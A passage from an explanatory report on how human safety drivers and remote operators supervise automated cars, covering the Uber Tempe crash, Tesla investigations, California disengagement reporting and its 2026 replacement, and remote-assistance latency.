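| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continues at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | No change |
| 3.9 | A vehicle, driving along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No change |
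| 2.5 | A bicycle, riding along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | No change | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | No change | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | The driver starts to steer, at 63 km/h |

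The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber had also not designed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, even though the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers. The drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely.

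The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force very abruptly. The software then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause was meant to give the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the car sounded its alert with 0.2 seconds left.

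An alert at 1.2 seconds would hardly have helped either. California's test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to respond to an alert, which would have left about a third of a second to brake.

The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up too late for anyone to stop the car. Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had roughly 22 metres left and, by the stopping-distance formula, needed about 21. The last chance to stop therefore came at almost the same moment as the software recognised the emergency, and slightly before the driver looked up.

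An attentive driver would have had much longer. The road was lit, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB allowed for the fact that drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane, and the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg. The board calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection, would have stopped in time. It apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop. But a braking car also takes longer to reach a given point, so a calculation by distance gives a somewhat larger time budget from the end of the curve:

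(74 − 22) / 20 = 2.6 s

Without a warning, an attentive supervisor would take an estimated 1.8 seconds on average to respond, so most would have stopped the car in time. If their times varied as much as in the earlier illustration of the slow tail, about one in six would still have been too late.

Even if the car had braked too late to stop, slowing down might have saved Herzberg by giving her time to walk clear. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking system would have handled 20 variations of her path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, the system started to brake only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, yet it avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. Uber's cars switched this system off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies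 and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

### One person as the last safeguard

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of the drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

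A camera filmed the driver during the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone. On her first lap of the route, on the road where the crash later happened, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. At the speed limit, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time.

Anyone who watched such a recording would have seen the problem, but supervisors rarely watched any, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever checked hers. The company usually checked recordings because someone had reported a possible violation, and it sometimes found one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone rules, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine.

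About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. A tablet made recording simpler, so Uber gave that task to the driver, which allowed the company to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have spotted Herzberg or, perhaps more importantly, discouraged the driver from watching a television show.

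Putting the driver first in the list of causes is reasonable, because she had enough time to react and broke a clear rule. But Uber had disabled or removed nearly everything else that could have stopped the car. It depended on one person to watch a mostly reliable system for hours, a task that vigilance research had long shown people do badly.

### Crashes that left little time

A car from Pony.ai, a Chinese-American developer of self-driving taxis, crashed in Fremont, California, on 28 October 2021 after a failure that left much less time to react. The software compared two records of the car's location, and a tiny rounding error made them seem not to match. This false alarm shut down the whole driving system, the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). Less than 2.5 seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median. Nobody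 was hurt, and Pony.ai corrected the code that evening.

There was apparently no one aboard the car, and so no safety driver who could have reacted in time. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) describes the car as operating in "driverless autonomous mode", and Pandaily's *Pony.ai to Issue Autonomous Driving Recall in U.S* calls it completely unmanned. The company's own account in California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) states that the car was changing lanes and mentions no occupant. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded by suspending Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing, as Claims Journal (2021) reported.

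The crash is therefore not evidence about human reactions. A safety driver might even have prevented it. If the shutdown had set off an alert and the driver had responded in the usual 0.83 seconds, there would have been up to 1.7 seconds left to steer away from the median, which is tight in the middle of a lane change but possible. The more basic problem was that the software responded to a suspected fault by switching off, which is dangerous when the car is moving.

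In a crash on a motorway in the Chinese province of Anhui, a person did take over quickly, and three people still died. The driver was an ordinary motorist in a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car whose assistance system steers and controls the speed on motorways. On 29 March 2025 the car approached roadworks that diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduces the log that Xiaomi published:

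| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The assistance system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns of mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car asks the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right, with the pedal at 38% |
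| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits a concrete barrier at an estimated 97 km/h |

The driver took over about one second after the warning, much faster than the average of 2.7 seconds in experiments. The log records only whole seconds and gives a range for the time of impact, so it is harder to tell whether a perfect response would have been enough. At 116 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 74 metres to stop. With a one-second delay, it travels another 32 metres before braking, for a total of 106 metres. If the impact came two seconds after the warning, the barrier was at most 64 metres away and nobody could have stopped in time. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact at four seconds, in which case the barrier could have been almost 130 metres away and hard braking might just have been enough. The car slowed by only 19 km/h, which fits either fairly hard braking for one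 second or gentle braking for three.

Either way, the car warned the driver far too late for a person to rely on the warning. Xiaomi also said that the car's automatic emergency braking did not support this type of obstacle, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The driver might have seen the roadworks earlier by watching the road, but the log isn't enough to establish that. The log also comes from Xiaomi, which has an interest in the outcome, and the car's owner told a newspaper that he was sceptical of the company's account. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s over a safety risk in the driving assistance, according to the OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025).

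### Tesla drivers who could see the hazard

Individual crashes can't show which of these problems is more common. The best evidence comes from NHTSA's investigation EA22002 into Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise constantly. The drivers were customers without the training of a professional safety driver.

NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes to measure how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them (54%), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for more than ten. The agency wrote that outcomes were often severe because neither the system nor the driver reacted appropriately. Fortune (2022) reported similar results from an earlier stage of the investigation, which focused on crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In the cases with video, drivers should have seen those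 vehicles eight seconds before impact on average. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash.

The drivers who crashed in the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues behaved in much the same way. If the Tesla drivers were also waiting for the car to act, they had less than five seconds to catch its mistake, even though the fire engine was visible for that long, because the mistake only showed when the car failed to brake.

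A car approaching a red light at 50 km/h has to start braking 32 metres before the stop line if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s². A supervisor who brakes hard, at 7 m/s², has to start no later than 14 metres before it. Even if the light has been visible for ten seconds, a supervisor who waits to see whether the car brakes by itself has only (32 − 14) / 13.9, or about 1.3 seconds, to realise that it won't and hit the brakes. Supervisors could avoid this time limit by braking early every time, but then they would hardly be using the system.

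NHTSA's figures also come only from crashes. They leave out drivers who took over in time, so they help explain how supervision fails but not how often. NHTSA still concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It closed the investigation after Tesla recalled every vehicle with Autopilot.

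NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also handles city streets but still needs supervision. In October 2024 it began investigating about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars for running red lights and entering lanes in the wrong direction. It had 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua report in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

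In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson used NHTSA filings to identify more deaths in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly active (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). The public filings are redacted, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much time the drivers had to react.

An active system is not necessarily the cause of a crash, though, because a person who can override the software at any moment can also make things worse. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. A driver assistance system was reportedly in use, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Federal investigators later said that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to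 blame in crash* (2026).

### Millions of uneventful miles

A lot of other testing took place without a disaster. When Pony.ai lost its California permit for testing with safety drivers in 2022, it said it had driven 6.8 million autonomous miles without an injury, according to CleanTechnica's *Pony.ai Loses California AV Testing Permit* (2022). Uber's record before Tempe also looked good. From September 2016 until then, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Test cars braking at odd moments may have caused some of those 33, but Uber's cars had rarely run into anything themselves.

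Even with no injuries in 6.8 million miles, the true injury rate could be as high as one per 2.3 million miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. The record is almost no help in estimating the risk of death. Roughly one death occurs per 80 million miles driven on American roads, so even a fairly careless test programme could easily drive 6.8 million miles without one.

Google's replays of its drivers' takeovers suggest that supervisors surely deserve some of the credit. In one of Uber's 37 incidents, the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane and hit a parked car, which was probably the better outcome.

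But the conditions were also easy. In Tempe, Uber's cars drove only on routes the company had already mapped, at no more than 72 km/h, and avoided highways, heavy rain and snow. They had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. On most of those trips, a safety driver could probably have looked away for long stretches without consequence, as the driver in the Tempe crash did on her first lap.

A supervisor with a clean record may therefore be good or just lucky. The Tempe driver had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Checking driving records is no better at finding inattentive drivers. The DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit over the driving records of three of its 71 safety drivers, according to The Robot Report, but the Tempe driver had no reportable crashes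 in the previous ten years.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited its cars to 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed the Volvo can stop in about 7 metres, compared with 22 in Tempe, so the slower driving may well have improved safety as much as the better supervision did.

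## What do disengagement reports show?

Crash investigations cover cases where supervision failed. When a safety driver takes over in time, there is usually no crash, and outsiders learn of the takeover only if the company has to report it. California required such reports from 2014 to 2026. Journalists and campaigners used them to rank companies, but the reports recorded only how often people took over, without showing how often this prevented a crash.

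### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, which took effect in September 2014, defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology fails or because safe operation requires the safety driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, switching the automation off counts as a disengagement if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public requires it.

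Every company with a testing permit had to report its disengagements each January for the twelve months through November. For each one, it had to give the type of road, explain in plain language what had happened, and state whether the technology, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode. It also had to report the miles each car had driven each month.

The reports left out a lot of driving. Companies did not have to include driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation or with systems below Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They also did not have to report disengagements in commercial service, which became the largest omission. The robotaxi company Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according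 to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Most of those miles were presumably commercial and so exempt.

### The last figures

The final reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in that time, 4.192 million of them without a driver. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* gives the state's figures for three companies:

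| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, which is close to the 9 million minus the driverless miles, so the table apparently covers only cars with a safety driver.

Zoox reports three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo and 94 times as many as Nuro. These gaps are too large to be chance. Although Zoox had only 20 disengagements, its long-run average is probably between 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement, well above Waymo's. But these figures are not enough to tell whether the difference comes from the software, the roads or the test drivers. The California DMV states that the reports are not for comparing companies.

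One problem is that each company decides what counts as a disengagement, as The Robot Report points out. Under the regulation, a takeover counts if safe operation "requires" it, and two honest engineers can easily disagree about when it does. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things.

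Disengagement figures depend just as much on the roads where a company tests. Waymo estimates that, on the streets where it operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. A company could probably improve its figures considerably just by testing in Los Angeles instead of San Francisco.

The safety driver's caution also changes the count. Suppose a car gets into ten doubtful situations every 10,000 miles and would crash in one of them. A safety driver who takes over every time prevents the crash and records one disengagement per 1,000 miles. One who waits to be sure might record one per 10,000 miles, but has less time to prevent the crash. One who isn't watching the road records no disengagements before the car crashes. The least attentive driver therefore records the fewest disengagements, and a company that wants its figures to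 look good has a reason to tell its drivers to wait.

Comparing a company with its own past is not much more reliable than comparing it with other companies. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement in the 2020 reporting year. Its 2025 figure is about a third lower, although by then it had driven many millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. Perhaps its safety drivers now mostly supervise new software or unfamiliar roads, where more goes wrong.

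Cruise reported 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020, almost level with Waymo. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres) after a human driver had knocked her into its path. California withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company never resumed driverless service. Readers could not have told from a count of takeovers that the car might move off with a person underneath it.

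### What would have happened without the takeover

A takeover prevents a crash only if the car would otherwise have crashed, and nobody gets to see that. Engineers can try to find out by counterfactual simulation, which means simulating what would have happened if the person had not stepped in. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo did this:

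1. The simulator starts with the car's position and speed just before the takeover and gives the software the recorded sensor data. The software then drives on as if nobody had intervened.
2. If the simulated car never overlaps with the recorded position of another road user, the takeover prevented no collision.
3. If they do overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces the other road user's recorded movements.
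4. If they still touch, engineers estimate how severe the contact would have been.

The third step is necessary because other people would have reacted differently if the safety driver had not taken over. Schwall and colleagues imagine a Waymo car that slows down for a pedestrian beside a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the car behind runs into it, but only because that car moves as it did in the recording, when it was following a car that had sped up. A real driver would probably have braked.

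The study covers 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. It counts every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
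| Pedestrian or cyclist hits the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, but the safety driver had made them milder. In the other 27, the safety driver's takeover prevented contact. If the simulations are right, safety drivers prevented more than half of all contacts, including most of those at junctions. In four cases, for example, a car tried to pass on the right of a Waymo car that was about to turn right, and the safety driver took over before the Waymo car turned. Safety drivers prevented hardly any rear-end collisions, most of which involved another car running into a Waymo car that had stopped or was slowing down.

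These catches were rare, about one every 226,000 miles. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation, so 27 catches imply at least 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. That is over a hundred times as often as Waymo reported in California in 2020, mainly because Schwall and colleagues count every switch out of autonomous mode. A safety driver who covers 150 miles a day, 250 days a year, would take over most days but prevent a contact only about once every six years. Bainbridge thought people could not sustain this kind of vigilance.

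The share of takeovers that were necessary also depends on which takeovers a company counts, so the figure means little unless the company explains what it counted. Among the takeovers that Google had classed as safety-related before replaying them, about one in five would have ended in a collision without the driver's intervention.

Waymo also assessed its own performance, using its own models of human behaviour. Each model gives a single response to a situation, but real people's responses vary, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a crash. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. The simulations are most reliable for the few seconds after a takeover, when most of the relevant crashes would occur.

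Waymo has also simulated its software in place of the human drivers in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The simulations included no human supervisor, so they can't show how much a supervisor adds to safety.

### How many miles without a death

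A company could ignore takeovers and count only the harm that occurs. For deaths, this takes an enormous number of miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

At any higher rate, at least one death would have been more than 95% likely. The same rule gave the bound on Pony.ai's injury rate.

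Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to fatal crashes in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show that its cars stay below the lower figure, a company would have to drive

3 / 0.000000011 ≈ 273 million miles

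without a single death. Kalra and Paddock arrived at 275 million with a slightly lower death rate. At the pace of California's last reporting year, all the test cars in the state together would need thirty years. If one death occurs along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the distance grows to about 430 million miles.

Proving a modest improvement takes even longer. If automated cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, then over 5 billion miles human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and automated cars about 44. Chance can easily shift a count of 44 by 11, so the difference would be barely detectable. This is why RAND concluded, in a passage quoted by Consumer Watchdog, that companies would need hundreds of millions of miles "and sometimes billions".

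All these calculations assume that the car's driving policy stays the same. A learning agent changes its policy as it drives, so miles driven under last month's policy are only indirect evidence about the safety of this month's. Companies pool results from different software versions, which is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the one before. But a single bad update can break that assumption, and the drop in safety would take a long time to show in the average over all miles driven.

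### Crash rates without a safety driver

Less serious crashes are common enough to measure. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used crashes from 2021 to 2024.

The main difficulty was finding comparable crashes. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, they had 736 crashes of automated cars and judged only 22% of them clearly or possibly reportable.

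Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles, compared with 900,509 in 222 billion miles for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Because 64 crashes is a small sample, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6, still far below the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

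Waymo's own figures are newer and more favourable. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Compared with Waymo's estimates for human drivers on similar streets, they had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

If there had been no deaths, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate. But by then companies had reported two deaths involving automated vehicles to the federal government, according to the California State Assembly, and the rule would not apply if either involved a driverless Waymo car. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

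One objection to the size of these reductions is that about half of the driverless cars that crash are empty, so there is nobody inside to injure (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. Among occupied driverless cars alone, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its rate of crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed was 95% lower than the rate for human drivers. Empty cars may exaggerate the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain why hard impacts are so much rarer.

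Jang also found that the companies' descriptions of crashes can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model classifying the descriptions identified only 7 of these, apparently because it followed the company's account. Teoh and colleagues also relied on such descriptions, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. They consider the method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

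The comparison is also limited to Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough mileage to calculate their rates. It leaves out freeways and could not adjust for the time of day. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain all of a reduction as large as two-thirds.

Waymo removed the safety drivers only after years of testing with them, so the results from its driverless cars describe software that had already passed the most dangerous stage of its development. They can't show how many people earlier versions would have hit without a driver there to take over.

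### What replaced the reports

On 28 April 2026 California ended disengagement reporting. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the industry had unanimously opposed the reporting requirement and argued that crash rates measure safety more directly. The department agreed, and wanted to avoid receiving too many reports about routine takeovers. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must now report.

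| Report | What counts | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, and a person takes over | Tests with a safety driver, and Level 3 cars in commercial use |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless tests and commercial service |
| Hard braking | In autonomous mode, the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and loses at least 3 m/s | All tests, on roads with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more |
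| Miles | Distance driven | Tests and commercial service |
| Crashes | Crashes in California that meet the federal criteria | Tests and commercial service |

Companies report most of this monthly for test cars and quarterly for commercial ones. The first monthly reports were due in August 2026.

The new figures should be much easier to compare because a car can measure its own braking, so nobody has to judge whether a takeover was necessary. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second slows by 3 m/s, which counts whichever company built it. Commercial service is also no longer exempt from most of the rules. The department had previously learned of stranded driverless cars only from news reports and social media. If it publishes every company's miles and crashes, researchers could also calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, at least in California.

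The rules also require a company to test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing it without one. On its own, this is weak evidence of safety. Even with no crashes in those miles, the 3/n rule means the true rate could still be as high as one crash per 17,000 miles, about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS comparison. So the company must also submit a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, according to Inside Global Tech.

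The public record of humans catching the car's mistakes has largely disappeared. Suppose the safety driver in Tempe had looked up in time and braked before the car reached Herzberg. Under the old rule, Uber would have had to report a disengagement and state that the driver had initiated it. Under the new rules, there would have been no crash to report, and the hard braking would have come from the driver, not from a car in autonomous mode. Uber could also have argued that nothing had malfunctioned, because the software was running as designed and had misjudged what it saw.

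A company might read the rule more broadly, since the California DMV asks for reports of safety-critical takeovers and lists the actions of other road users among the possible causes. But the takeover still has to respond to a system failure. Companies had told the department that disengagements, system failures and immobilisations all describe essentially the same event, in which a car that cannot continue reaches a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. That description doesn't fit a car that drives towards a pedestrian without detecting a problem. Reports of hard braking also miss cars that fail to brake, because they cover only cars that brake too sharply.

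In the old reports, the few catches that mattered were hard to find among thousands of routine takeovers. A more useful rule would have required companies to keep reporting takeovers, simulate what would have happened without each one, and let others inspect the method. Companies can still run such simulations, as Waymo did for 2019, but the new rules do not require them to publish the results.

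## Can a remote operator serve as the safety net?

When a company removes the safety driver, the nearest person who can help may be in an office in another state or country. That person can often get a stuck car moving again but is too slow to prevent most crashes. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States largely accept this and say the car has to be safe without help. Several incidents since 2023 suggest that the cars depend on remote staff more than that position implies.

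### How a car requests help

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while it keeps driving itself, whereas in remote driving that person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Most American companies say they use only remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The letter was a reply to Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies in February 2026 how their remote staff work.

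The two methods differ at every step of a request.

| Step | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects trouble | The software sends a question or a proposed plan | The software or a person calls for a remote driver |
| The car slows or stops | Often, though it may also drive on and solve the problem itself | At Tesla, the car must be almost stationary before the handover |
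| An operator connects | Anyone who is free and trained for that type of request | Someone who can stay connected for the whole manoeuvre |
| The operator grasps the scene | Well enough to answer one question | Well enough to drive, and again each time something moves |
| The operator responds | Says yes or no, approves a plan or suggests a path | Steers and brakes continuously |
| The car acts | It checks the advice against its sensors and may reject it | It carries out the commands, within limits such as a top speed |

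In an example of remote assistance from Motional, a robotaxi developer, a car comes across unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a proposed plan to a centre in Las Vegas. A remote agent there approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The car carries out the manoeuvre only if its sensors show the way is clear.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software in its cars resolves the vast majority of its requests to remote agents before an agent replies. After replying, an agent returns to a common pool, and their next request may come from a different car.

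Remote assistants avoid the vigilance problem that safety drivers have, because they don't have to watch a car drive flawlessly for hours. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, which would be reckless for a safety driver but may be tolerable for someone who mainly responds to alerts.

But help arrives only if the car's software detects that it is needed. In Tempe, Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, far too late to ask for help. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it presumably won't ask at all. In November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The state then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways until the company fixes the problem. Later that month Waymo recalled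 all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

### When the operator drives

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving, and only as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). This is meant to get a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. The system also limits acceleration and checks connection quality before it accepts commands.

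Despite these limits, Tesla's remote operators crashed one car into a fence and another into a barricade, at 8 to 9 mph (13 to 14 km/h). A car at that speed can stop in little more than a metre once it starts braking, and neither obstacle was moving, so a delay of a few tenths of a second is unlikely to explain the crashes on its own. The operators may have misjudged the distance or had a poor view. The speed limit did make the crashes much milder than they would have been at normal speed.

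Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

### What the delay adds

Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its display to the operator, or between a command and its effect. Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies for average and worst-case figures, and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, lists those they were willing to give.

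| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 ms | Not listed |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

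It is unfortunate that Tesla gave no figures, because latency matters most for remote driving.

The delays in both directions between car and operator add up to about 0.3 seconds for Waymo's American agents, 0.38 for Motional's and 0.5 for Waymo's agents in the Philippines. The delay from camera to screen also includes the time to compress and display the video, which the companies may not all have counted. Waymo defines its figure as the time to transmit information, while Nuro gives a "total delay" of a few hundred milliseconds in its letter. The companies reported all of these numbers themselves, so small differences between them mean little.

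Markey's office writes that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues. That paper describes a simulator study in which people already drove worse with a delay of about 300 milliseconds. This is good evidence that such delays impair driving, but it does not establish a threshold for danger, which would depend on speed. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 4.2 metres at 50 km/h but 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 16 km/h.

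At city speeds, the delay can keep a car from stopping in time. In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A person in the car who brakes after one second stops with 2.3 metres to spare. A remote driver who reacts just as quickly, over a link that adds 0.3 seconds in total, hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h. If the link adds half a second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h.

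Markey's office found no research or federal standard establishing how much latency is dangerous in remote assistance. The network is probably the smaller part of the delay. Waymo says the average time between a request and the advice, including transmission in both directions and the agent's work, is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, the network accounts for 6% with an agent in the United States and 10% with one in the Philippines, so moving every agent to the United States would save a fifth of a second.

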